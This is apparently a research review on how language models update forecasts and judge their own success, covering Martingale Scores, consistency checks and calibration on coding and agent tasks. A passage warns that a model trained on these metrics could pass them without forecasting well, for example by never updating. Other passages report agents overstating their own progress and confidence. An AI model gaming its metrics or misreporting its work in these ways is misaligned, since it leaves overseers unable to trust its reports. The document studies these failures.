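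People don't always overreact to striking news either. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) compared Kalshi's prices during 1,438 basketball games with a statistical estimate of each team's chances. When the estimate moved by ten percentage points in a minute, the price moved by only about 6.4 points and tended to drift further in the same direction over the next few minutes. In thinly traded markets, the underreaction was greater after conspicuous events such as three-point shots and lead changes.

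The order of the news can matter as well as its size. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged a defendant after three rounds of evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the same final probability whatever order the evidence comes in, but the models convicted much less often when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Telling the models to use Bayes' theorem didn't remove the problem.

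### Base models and chat models

Imran and colleagues tested base models, while Gao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Bini and colleagues tested chat models. Taken at face value, these results suggest that chat training turns underreaction into overreaction. Alur and colleagues' theory of hedging implies the opposite, since they think training on human feedback makes models too cautious.

Gao and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that chat training may reinforce the extrapolation a model has learned from human writing, because the people who rate its answers may extrapolate too.

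*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) comes closer to the comparison needed because it looked at the effect of instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The models often started with the wrong probability for heads, but then updated roughly as Bayes' theorem requires when they were shown more flips. Most of the remaining error came from the starting point. If a tester assumes that a model starts at 50% when it actually starts at 70%, a correct update could look like an overreaction to heads or an underreaction to tails.

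Coin flips are much simpler than news. No published study seems to have run the error-on-revision regression on both a base model and the chat model made from it. Developers release many downloadable models in both versions, so this would be one of the easier gaps to fill.

### An experiment that would separate them

The same model should forecast the same events, with the news given sometimes in words and sometimes in numbers. Artificial events are the best place to start, since the tester can calculate the right answer. For example, a fictional company's monthly sales, measured as a difference from normal, could follow a first-order autoregressive series. The tester gives the model 40 past values and collects its forecasts. The tester then gives it the latest value, either in a short article or as a number, and has it forecast the same months again.

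Both versions must contain the same information. One way to start is with the method in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026), which translated share price moves into words using fixed bands, so that a move of one to two times the usual size was always "moderate", and then added the exact multiple. For this test, the article would leave out the multiple, and the numerical version would give the middle of the same band. The articles should also have a neutral tone and vary in their wording, because commentary easily swayed Khaybullina's models. Khaybullina also found that one small model changed its prediction in 83% of cases when the labels A and B swapped meanings, a problem that asking for a number would avoid.

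Let εₜ be the surprise in the latest value. The tester regresses the revision on it:

Fₜxₜ₊ₕ − Fₜ₋₁xₜ₊ₕ = a + wεₜ + u.

An efficient forecaster has w = ρʰ. A higher w means overreaction and a lower one means underreaction. Random scatter in the forecasts goes into u, so it doesn't bias the estimate of w, and chance variation in later outcomes doesn't affect the estimate.

Each explanation predicts a different result:

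- If the format matters, w will be too low for articles and too high for numbers at the same ρ and h.
- If the explanation is how long the news matters, w will be too high for small ρ and too low for large ρ in both formats.
- If the horizon matters, the sign of w − ρʰ will change with h.
- If the size of the news matters, a plot of revisions against surprises will be curved.
- If chat training matters, the base and chat versions of the model will differ on identical prompts.

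With shocks of 20 and a scatter of 15 in the revisions, 1,000 series per condition would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 in w between the formats. Testing three levels of persistence, two formats and two versions of the model would take 24,000 prompts, and each prompt could cover several forecast horizons. Gao and colleagues used about 30,000 forecasting problems just to train their model.

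Repeating the experiment with real news would be harder because nobody knows exactly how far a forecast should move. The market's reaction is a poor guide, and models don't seem able to correct it. When Dehkordi and colleagues asked models whether share prices had moved too much or too little after company news, none could tell. Even after they hid the companies' names, three commercial models could pick the right company from four candidates 62% to 74% of the time. A tester would therefore need news from after the model's training, and many more resolved events than the 165 that are enough to detect a slope of 1 in a single condition.

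## Testing a model's revisions without waiting for outcomes

A tester who needs hundreds of resolved events may have to wait months for them, or years if the forecasts are about 2030. The martingale property allows a test today. Let F₁ and F₂ be efficient forecasts of the same event, where the second uses everything the first did plus some news. Then

E(F₂ | I₁) = E[E(Y | I₂) | I₁] = E(Y | I₁) = F₁.

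The outcome Y appears only in the middle of this line, so a tester who has both forecasts can check, without knowing Y, whether the second equals the first on average. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts was inefficient.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a regression of the change in a model's belief on its earlier belief:

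b₂ − b₁ = β₀ + Mb₁ + u.

Here b₁ and b₂ are the probabilities before and after some reasoning, and the slope M is the Martingale Score. Under the martingale property, the average change is zero for every value of b₁, so M should be zero. This test needs only two forecasts of each event, unlike Nordhaus's test of revisions.

He and colleagues interpret a positive score as belief entrenchment, meaning a systematic tendency to update towards what the model already believed, regardless of the evidence. They tested six models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and the Maverick and Scout versions of Llama 4) on three kinds of question:

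- **Forecasting:** questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket.
- **Opinions:** statements from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments.
- **Paper review:** whether ICLR, a machine-learning conference, accepted a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

Each model either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself. It did so without a system prompt, with one telling it to consider that it might be wrong, and with one telling it to argue only for its existing belief. A separate judge model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step. This produced 18 scores for each kind of question and method of reasoning:

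| Questions | Reasoning | Positive scores | Positive and significant | Average score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forecasting | Chain of thought | 18 | 15 | 0.037 |
| Opinions | Chain of thought | 18 | 18 | 0.103 |
| Paper review | Chain of thought | 15 | 15 | 0.057 |
| Forecasting | Debate | 6 | 0 | −0.010 |
| Opinions | Debate | 17 | 4 | 0.072 |
| Paper review | Debate | 18 | 11 | 0.143 |

Of the 54 chain-of-thought scores, 51 were positive. He et al. report an average of 0.086 for paper review, but this seems to omit the minus signs on the three negative scores. With the signs included, the average is 0.057.

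These scores are for a single step of reasoning. With a score of 0.037, a 30-point gap between two beliefs grows to about 31 points after one step. If the score stayed the same for ten steps, the gap would reach 43 points.

He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. The forecasting scores support this to some extent, but the debate scores are much less precise than the chain-of-thought scores. DeepSeek V3's debate score of −0.093 was not significant, even though DeepSeek R1's chain-of-thought score of 0.012, which is closer to zero, was. In paper review, 13 of the 18 debate scores were higher than the corresponding chain-of-thought scores.

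### Whose beliefs changed

He et al. asked GPT-4o, as an independent observer, for its own probability before the first step and after each step. The scores measure how much a model's argument changed GPT-4o's probability, which may differ from how much the model's own probability changed. A model could reason well and still get a positive score if GPT-4o changes its probability too much in response to arguments that support its existing view.

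A model with entrenched beliefs could also get a negative score. Suppose a model argues for accepting every paper. GPT-4o's probabilities will all rise towards 100%, and the lowest ones have the most room to rise, so the slope will be negative. This might explain why the three negative chain-of-thought scores all came from paper review with the prompt to argue only for the existing belief, even though that prompt should have produced the strongest entrenchment.

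GPT-4o's probabilities correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of other judge models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human evaluators, on about 20 questions each. This is good evidence that different readers react similarly to the same text, but they could all be wrong about what the model believed. Random noise in the judge's probabilities is unlikely to explain the positive scores, since Akke and colleagues show that it pushes the score below zero.

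With multiple-choice questions, a tester can calculate the model's probability for each option without using a judge. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, which answered the same commonsense question repeatedly with its earlier answers in its context. Those answers contained no outside information, so the average probabilities should have stayed constant, but they drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of earlier answers with five that the model had given independently removed most of the drift.

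In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had found nearly the reverse with sequences of random yes-or-no values. Most models passed on short continuations of the sequence but failed on longer ones. The models had no position to defend in either experiment, so martingale violations can occur without anything like confirmation bias.

### Entrenched, or too timid at first?

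Even if a tester could measure the model's beliefs perfectly, a positive score would have more than one explanation. Suppose a model starts at 30% on half of its questions and 70% on the other half, and reasoning moves these beliefs to 25% and 75%. The beliefs change by −0.05 at 0.30 and +0.05 at 0.70, so the score is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25.

Whether the reasoning helped depends on how often the events happen. The table assumes that the 30% group mirrors the 70% group:

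| How often the 70% group happens | First belief | Second belief | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 75% | Too timid | Correct | 0.1900 | 0.1875 |
| 72.5% | Too timid | Too extreme | 0.2000 | 0.2000 |
| 70% | Correct | Too extreme | 0.2100 | 0.2125 |

In the first row, a regression of outcomes on first beliefs has a slope of 1 + M = 1.25, the usual sign of timid forecasts, and the reasoning corrected them. In the last row, the regression on first beliefs has a slope of 1 and the regression on second beliefs has a slope of 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the reasoning made good forecasts too extreme. The score is 0.25 in every row, so telling the rows apart requires outcomes.

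For an 80% chance of telling 70% from 75% at the 5% level, a tester would need the outcomes of a little over 600 independent events. If individual revisions varied around these averages with a standard deviation of ten points, about 30 questions would be enough to detect the positive score. The tester would then know that at least one of the two beliefs was off by 2.5 points or more on average, but not which one.

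A model's first beliefs are quite plausibly too cautious, given the hedging that Alur and colleagues described. A model that hedges at first and becomes more confident after thinking would get a positive score for improving its forecasts.

He and colleagues have some evidence from outcomes that scores further from zero go with less accurate forecasts, based on a comparison across their combinations of model, prompt and reasoning method. For chain of thought on forecasting questions, a score of zero corresponded to a mean squared error slightly below 0.25, the error from answering 50% every time, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to an error above 0.25. The association remained after they adjusted for possible confounders such as the model and the prompt.

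This fits their interpretation, since a model with so little useful information should not be moving away from 50%. But they used the absolute value of the score, so −0.04 counted the same as +0.04. The association is therefore not evidence about entrenchment specifically. They also compared different setups, whereas the question is whether the same forecasts got better or worse during the reasoning. He and colleagues say they did not demonstrate the association in paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

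They also compared beliefs before and after reasoning, and found that they tended to move slightly closer to the outcome. But they measured this by absolute distance, which rewards extreme forecasts. In the example, the average distance falls from 0.40 to 0.375 if the 70% group happens 75% of the time, but it also falls, from 0.42 to 0.40, if the group happens 70% of the time. Comparing the squared error before and after reasoning would have been more informative.

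The r/ChangeMyView questions have no outcomes to compare with. He et al. worry that entrenchment is worse on questions where nobody can check the answers, but the evidence for calling it entrenchment is also weakest on those questions.

Negative scores are ambiguous too. Akke and colleagues interpret theirs as overreaction to new data. If a model revises one belief from 30% to 35% and another from 70% to 65%, the revisions are a mistake if the first beliefs were correct but an improvement if they were too extreme. Akke and colleagues also point out that an agent can choose its experiments well or badly whether or not it satisfies the martingale property.

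### Checking related forecasts against each other

A tester can also look for contradictions between forecasts made on the same day. Suppose a model gives a bill a 50% chance of passing by June and a committee a 60% chance of approving it next week. It says the bill has an 80% chance of passing if the committee approves it and a 20% chance otherwise. These answers imply an overall chance of

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56.

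The model's answers about the committee imply that its forecast for the bill should rise by six points on average next week. This violates the martingale property, and the tester can detect the violation without waiting for the committee's decision.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this check, under the name expected evidence, and nine others. It measures the size of each violation by arbitrage, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. If a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, a trader can sell it a bet that pays $1 on each outcome, collecting $1.10 in total and paying out only $1.

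Their measure uses a market maker with logarithmic prices, for which the guaranteed profit on an event and its complement is

V = −2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)],

where p is the forecast for the event and q is the forecast for its complement. V is zero if p + q = 1. It is about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. For 89% and 1%, which are also ten points away from adding up, it is more than five times as large, because a ten-point mistake matters more near 0% or 100%.

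The table gives o1-mini's results on five of the checks for questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another prediction market. It also gives the correlation between violations and mean squared error across the forecasters tested, both for these questions and for others based on news articles:

| Check | Rule | o1-mini failures | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
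| Complement | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same question, same forecast | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | Present forecast = average of the conditional forecasts | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the expected-evidence check, which is the closest to the martingale property, predicted it poorly. The second result is not very stable, because an alternative measure of inconsistency gave the expected-evidence check correlations of 0.77 and 0.06. Paleka and colleagues tested a limited range of forecasters and note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which probably accounts for some of the correlations.

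Paleka and colleagues tried to use the contradictions to improve the forecasts. They had GPT-4o-mini forecast several related questions, then replaced its answers with the consistent ones that an arbitrageur would bet on. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but did not reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy.

### Consistent and accurate forecasts

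*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) explains why consistency alone is not enough. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right, because any win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. The smallest change that removes the contradiction is to set both to 45%. If the correct probabilities are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, it moves the first forecast away from the correct value. As with the beliefs of 30% and 70%, the contradiction doesn't show which forecast to change.

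Yuan and colleagues used the reasoning behind forecasts to revise them. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the web, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write related questions for each original question. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read the whole group of questions, forecasts and reasoning and produce new forecasts. The training rewarded accuracy and consistency, and penalized large departures from the original forecasts.

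On 1,587 ForecastBench questions, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.152 to 0.138 (9.3%) and the three measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. Forecasts for an event and its complement should add up to 100%. The original forecasts were typically off by about 22 points, and the new ones by about 7.

The comparisons with other methods suggest that the consistency was not what made the forecasts more accurate:

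| Method | Change in squared error | Change in violations, complements and other exhaustive sets | Change in violations, nested events |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Smallest change that gives consistency | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Full method without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
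| Full method without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Ten forecasts of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

Of the two methods that enforced perfect consistency, one slightly improved accuracy and the other reduced it. Removing the consistency penalty did not reduce accuracy, but removing the reasoning eliminated most of the full method's gain. The related questions made little difference to accuracy, since the model did about as well with ten separate forecasts of the same question. Simply averaging ten GPT-5.1 forecasts reduced the squared error by 6.6%, which was not significantly worse than the full method.

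Yuan and colleagues add a way to make forecasts consistent without losing accuracy. This is useful in itself because it is hard to base a decision on forecasts that contradict each other.

They also tried multiplying the log odds by √3, the correction for hedging that had improved the Bridgewater system's forecasts. Here it increased the squared error by 1.7%. Moving probabilities away from 50% therefore helped one AI forecaster and harmed another, and telling which required knowing the outcomes.

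### Passing without forecasting well

Wilkinson and Ferro prove that a series of forecasts for one event is calibrated, given the earlier forecasts, if and only if the series is a martingale and the last forecast matches how often the event happens given all the forecasts in the series. A test without outcomes can check only the martingale condition.

A forecaster who never updates always meets that condition, however wrong the forecasts are, because every revision is zero, which makes the Martingale Score zero too. Augenblick and Rabin's movement test can't detect the problem before the outcomes arrive either.

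A forecaster who reacts to meaningless news can pass as well. Suppose a model starts at 50% and moves to 80% or 20% depending on a coin toss. Nobody can predict the direction of the revision, but the events the model rates at 80% happen only half the time. The consistency checks have a similar weakness. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model can pass the complement, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks by answering 50% to every question.

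A model can pass these tests without forecasting well, which matters most if developers train models to pass them. He et al. suggest using the Martingale Score as a training objective, but the easiest way for a model to get a score of zero is to keep its first answer. Paleka et al. similarly warn that a model could learn to satisfy consistency checks without forecasting any better. Yuan et al. reduced this risk by including the squared error on resolved questions in the training objective, but that required waiting for the outcomes.

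## The case that models overrate themselves

A tester can usually check a model's forecast of its own performance within minutes, by having it attempt the task and grading the result. Most models tested this way predict more success than they achieve, although some newer ones underrate themselves. The models' errors also tend to be predictable from information they had already seen or written, such as the kind of task or their own rating of how much effort it took.

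### The tests on ten tasks

Suppose a model estimates its chance of solving each of ten coding tasks, then attempts each one once. Each task's description shows whether it is short or long.

| Task | Length | Predicted chance | Result | Error |
|---:|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | Short | 95% | Solved | +0.05 |
| 2 | Short | 90% | Solved | +0.10 |
| 3 | Short | 80% | Solved | +0.20 |
| 4 | Short | 80% | Solved | +0.20 |
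| 5 | Short | 60% | Failed | −0.60 |
| 6 | Long | 95% | Solved | +0.05 |
| 7 | Long | 90% | Failed | −0.90 |
| 8 | Long | 90% | Failed | −0.90 |
| 9 | Long | 65% | Failed | −0.65 |
| 10 | Long | 55% | Failed | −0.55 |

The model predicts an 80% chance of success on average but solves 50% of the tasks, so its average error is −0.30. With only ten tasks, even this gap isn't statistically significant (t = −2.1; the threshold is ±2.26).

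Regressing outcomes on predictions gives

Y = −1.1 + 2F.

As the prediction rises from 60% to 80%, the fitted success rate rises from 10% to 50%. That is a slope of 2, and a slope above 1 means the predictions vary too little. But the slope has a standard error of about 1, so ten tasks are too few to establish this either.

To test for efficiency, the tester adds a feature g that the model knew before forecasting:

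Y = α + βF + γg + u.

An efficient forecaster has α = 0, β = 1 and γ = 0. If g is 1 for long tasks and 0 for short ones, γ is −0.56 here. This means that when the model predicts the same chance of success for a short task and a long one, it is about 56 percentage points less likely to solve the long one. Its predictions barely changed with length, averaging 81% for short tasks and 79% for long ones, but it solved 80% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones.

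The mean squared error is 0.28. The wrong level accounts for 0.09 of this and the wrong slope for 0.02. Adding length to the regression explains about 0.08 of the remaining 0.17. A tester who tries enough features will find some that seem to matter by chance, so it is best to choose the features in advance or check them on new tasks.

### Wrong level or wrong order

Subtracting 30 points from every prediction would correct their overall level, but the model would still have rated two tasks it failed above two it solved. Telling easy tasks from hard ones is a separate skill, called discrimination. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If every solved task is paired with every failed task, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the solved task had the higher prediction, with ties counting as half. The table has 25 such pairs. The model ranks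 19 correctly and ties on two, so its AUROC is 20/25 = 0.80. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. A model that gave all ten tasks 50% would have exactly the right level and an AUROC of 0.5. If it instead gave 99% to the tasks it would solve and 98% to the others, its AUROC would be 1, even though it was far too confident. The overconfident model would be much easier to fix, since a tester with some past results could rescale its predictions.

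Psychologists distinguish absolute accuracy, which is how closely confidence matches actual performance, from relative accuracy, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can be terrible at one and decent at the other. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash guess what 20 hand-drawn sketches showed. On average, it predicted it would get 10.03 right, got 0.93 right, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14.40 right. Yet its confidence in individual guesses tended to be higher when they were correct, with an AUROC of 0.74, not far below people's 0.79. Gemini's figure is imprecise because it made only about 28 correct guesses in 30 runs.

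The distinction also matters for judging remedies. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, then had another copy of each model review the finished code. GPT-5.2 Codex gave its solutions a 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates by 11 points for correct solutions and 12 points for incorrect ones, so the prompt reduced overconfidence without making the model better at telling the two apart. The reductions were 8 and 16 points for Claude Opus 4.5, and 5 and 18 points for Gemini 3 Pro. These larger reductions for incorrect solutions are more consistent with finding real bugs, although the difference between correct and incorrect solutions was not statistically significant for either model.

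### Predicting 1,140 coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured both level and discrimination on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. They showed each model a task, told it not to solve the task, and asked for its chance of success in a single attempt. They also warned it that a wrong prediction of success could lead to a very serious mistake. Each model attempted the task separately. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it, because those models could otherwise have solved the task in their hidden reasoning before forecasting.

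Every model overestimated its success rate, whether it came from the Llama, GPT or Claude family. Most still had some ability to tell their successes from their failures, with AUROCs above 0.5.

Barkan and colleagues then ranked the models in each family by general capability. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up in capability, and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trends. However, most Claude models had lower AUROCs than several of the Llama and GPT models, so Claude's gains mainly narrowed that gap.

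The gap between predicted and actual success can shrink without any improvement in self-knowledge. A model that predicted 90% for every task would become less overconfident just by getting better at coding. The rising AUROCs are therefore the more interesting part of the Claude result, since a model that always gave the same prediction would stay at 0.5.

### Learning from costly failures

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. The model could decline any contract, but if it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for an incorrect one. The tasks came from 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that they had all failed. The 512 sequences covered every possible combination of solvable and unsolvable tasks across the nine positions, so half of all contracts were solvable. Accepting every contract would earn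 nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

The earlier contracts and results stayed in the prompt, and the instructions included a statement that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence. Every model still predicted a success rate above 50% on the ninth contract.

The models differed more in what they did. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits had risen. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or its acceptance rate, and its profits stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 gained mostly by accepting fewer contracts, since they got only slightly better at picking the right ones.

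The models seem to have used their stated probabilities to make these decisions. They generally accepted a contract when their prediction was above some threshold and declined it otherwise. They were also risk-averse, so a small drop in confidence could make them accept far fewer contracts.

Staying above 50% is not enough to show underreaction. Suppose a model initially expects to solve 80% of tasks, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from ten earlier tasks. After four successes and four failures, it should expect to solve

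(8 + 4) / (10 + 8) = 67%.

It is harder to justify a forecast that barely changes. For the same results to lower an 80% forecast by only two points, the initial belief would need to carry as much weight as results from more than 100 earlier tasks. GPT-4.1 therefore fairly clearly seems to adjust too little for its own failures.

In this experiment, the error-on-revision regression could suggest the opposite. Every order of results appears once, so a run of failures doesn't help predict whether the next task is solvable. If a model lowers its forecast after an unlucky run, its errors will be less negative than after a lucky run. This gives a negative slope, the sign of overreaction, even though the forecasts may be too high after both. The average error is the better guide here because the model had to learn the overall success rate.

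### Forecasts that change during the work

Barkan and colleagues also tested ten models on 499 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A model could run up to 70 commands on each task and gave a new forecast of its success after each command. The martingale property implies that an efficient model's average forecast should stay level.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would eventually solve, which raised their AUROCs at first. But they also slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail, and their AUROCs later fell below where they had started. Their upward revisions and negative errors (outcomes below forecasts) count as overreaction. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

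Kaddour and colleagues found a different pattern on SWE-bench Pro. They asked for estimates before the work, at three points during it, and after a reviewer had seen the finished code:

| Model | Before | 25% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps | Review of finished code | Actual success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
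| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The drops in confidence during the work were predictable, which violates the martingale property. They also carried little information, because confidence fell by similar amounts on tasks that ended in success and in failure. Claude's fell slightly more on the tasks it solved. The reviewer was shown the finished code but not the work that produced it, so the final jump in confidence doesn't violate the martingale property. Still, the finished code seems to have raised confidence too much. For all three models, the AUROC was slightly lower after the work than before it, but the differences were within the margin of error.

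Newer models have some of the same problems. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, direct a simulated household agent through 100 tasks such as finding and eating bread. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or made the agent drop something. The models at first expected almost complete success and lowered their forecasts as they worked, but the forecasts were still too high at the end, which suggests that the models underreacted. Between consecutive reports, the forecast stayed the same 87.5% of the time, and about nine in ten of those unchanged forecasts were for complete success.

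In the same experiment, the models became more confident in their existing forecasts after reporting progress, even when they had made none, which suggests that they were responding to their own reports. In one case, a model inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, which was lying on the floor in full view.

Models therefore seem to underreact to evidence of failure in particular, while accepting signs of progress too readily. Claude Opus 4.5 is an exception, since its confidence fell too far. A single error-on-revision slope would obscure the difference between upward and downward revisions, so testers should estimate a separate slope for each.

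### What effort ratings add to confidence

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' confidence ratings leave out useful information. They gave 12 models 38 kinds of task, from coding and mathematics to translation and moral judgement. After answering, each model rated seven things from 1 to 10, including the effort the task required, its own ability, how pleasant the task was, and its confidence in the answer.

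Effort and ability generally predicted success better than confidence did. On the standard tasks, using each model's best rating instead of confidence raised AUROC by an average of 0.10 for proprietary models and 0.08 for open ones. On hard tasks, the gains were 0.07 and 0.09. Choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates these gains somewhat, but effort and ability consistently did better.

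A more direct test is whether effort helps to predict success once confidence is already in the regression. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this with McFadden's pseudo-R²,

R² = 1 − log L(full) / log L(null),

where L(full) is the likelihood of the observed successes and failures under the regression, and L(null) is their likelihood under a baseline that gives every answer the same chance. Adding effort to confidence raised the pseudo-R² by up to 0.11 on standard tasks and 0.14 on hard ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hard tasks, adding ability raised it by 0.115. Ratings of pleasantness and other feelings added almost nothing individually.

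This is an efficiency failure. Suppose a model rates its confidence as 9 on two groups of answers, but rates the effort as 3 for one group and 8 for the other. If it is right 90% of the time in the low-effort group and 60% in the high-effort group, then anyone who reads both ratings can predict its errors. The effort rating was certainly available to the model, because it always gave its confidence last, after the other six ratings.

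The failure may come partly from how the models report their confidence. If a model rates almost everything a 9 or a 10, its ratings can convey little of what it knows, and a rating that it spreads more widely will better separate successes from failures. The tester also needs graded answers to work out how much weight to give each rating. Averaging all seven ratings predicted failure worse than confidence alone.

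But models can make some use of this information when a prompt tells them to. Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models skip hard questions. Claude got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 35.2% after it considered its confidence, 39.4% after it considered effort, and 41.5% after it considered confidence, effort and ability together. Gemini 3 Flash improved only from 52.4% to 53.2% at best.

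Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, found a similar gap at the level of whole tasks. They had models predict outcomes such as diabetes or flight delays from rows of data in 31 datasets. The spread of GPT-4o's probabilities explained about 60% of the variation in its performance between datasets, and predicted that performance better than its own ratings of how well it would do. When it gave nearly every row the same probability, it tended to do badly. This is a less clear case of inefficiency, because GPT-4o rated itself from a description of the task, before producing those probabilities.

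A model's confidence also usually leaves out information from its past results. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) matched each new task with 50 similar tasks on which the model had reported similar confidence, and calculated how often it had been right. They averaged this rate with a new estimate that the model gave after reading about those tasks. On a set of hard reasoning questions, this raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.91 and cut its average calibration gap from 0.159 to 0.033. The method still beat stated confidence among questions that were equally hard for other models, so the past results added more than a measure of difficulty.

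A model can't use a record it hasn't been shown, so its original confidence wasn't necessarily inefficient, but the developer's failure to supply the record was. The grades also have to come from outside the model, because records in which the models graded their own past answers worked worse than records with no grades.

Models may have little information about themselves that an outsider couldn't learn. According to *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), they have little or no privileged information about whether their own answers are correct. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that an agent rewarded for accurate confidence learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which of its attempts at the same task would fail.

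### Confidence that barely follows difficulty

A good self-assessment takes the difficulty of the question into account. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. GPT-4o answered 94.8% correctly in high-school biology and 35.0% in expert chemistry, and the average gaps between its confidence and its accuracy were 2.9 and 48.5 points. If the gaps within each subject were mostly in the same direction, its average confidence was between 92% and 98% in biology and about 83% in chemistry, a fall of only about 8 to 14 points while its accuracy fell by 60.

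We should expect some flattening, because a model that can't distinguish hard questions from easy ones should give middling estimates for both. But an efficient model's errors would still average zero within each subject and level, because its estimates would account for what the question is about. GPT-4o's errors were close to zero for high-school biology but very negative for expert chemistry, so a tester could have predicted them from the type of question.

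*Blind Spots* (2026) reports a milder version of this in newer models, which estimated their chances of success on computer-terminal tasks before starting them. On the harder of two benchmarks, every model lowered its predictions, but by less than its success rate fell. Overconfidence rose from 13 to 15 points for GLM-5.2, and from 38 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

Xu and colleagues reduced overconfidence by asking models how many of ten questions they could answer, without having them answer any. Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, GPT-4o's calibration gap fell from 17.9 points when it estimated after answering to 13.2 when it estimated without answering. The gap fell from 24.7 to 14.5 for Llama 3 70B and from 38.7 to 13.8 for Claude 3 Sonnet. As with the finished code, producing an answer seems to make a model overconfident in it.

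For Llama and Claude, though, the method mainly lowered overall confidence, which remained fairly flat across subjects. Only GPT-4o's confidence became clearly more sensitive to difficulty. Lower confidence also worsened calibration where the questions were easy. In college biology, where Llama got about 90% right, its calibration gap grew from 5 points to 17 because its confidence was now too low.

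## The case that newer models underrate themselves

Most of the evidence that models overrate themselves comes from particular tasks, but recent models tend to underestimate their general capability when asked about it. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, tested this in December 2026 using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Variengien calls the findings "quick experimental results", so they carry less weight than the studies of coding tasks, but they cover some of the newest models.

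Epoch AI, a research group, calculates the index by combining a model's scores on many benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. A ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

### Models that don't know which model they are

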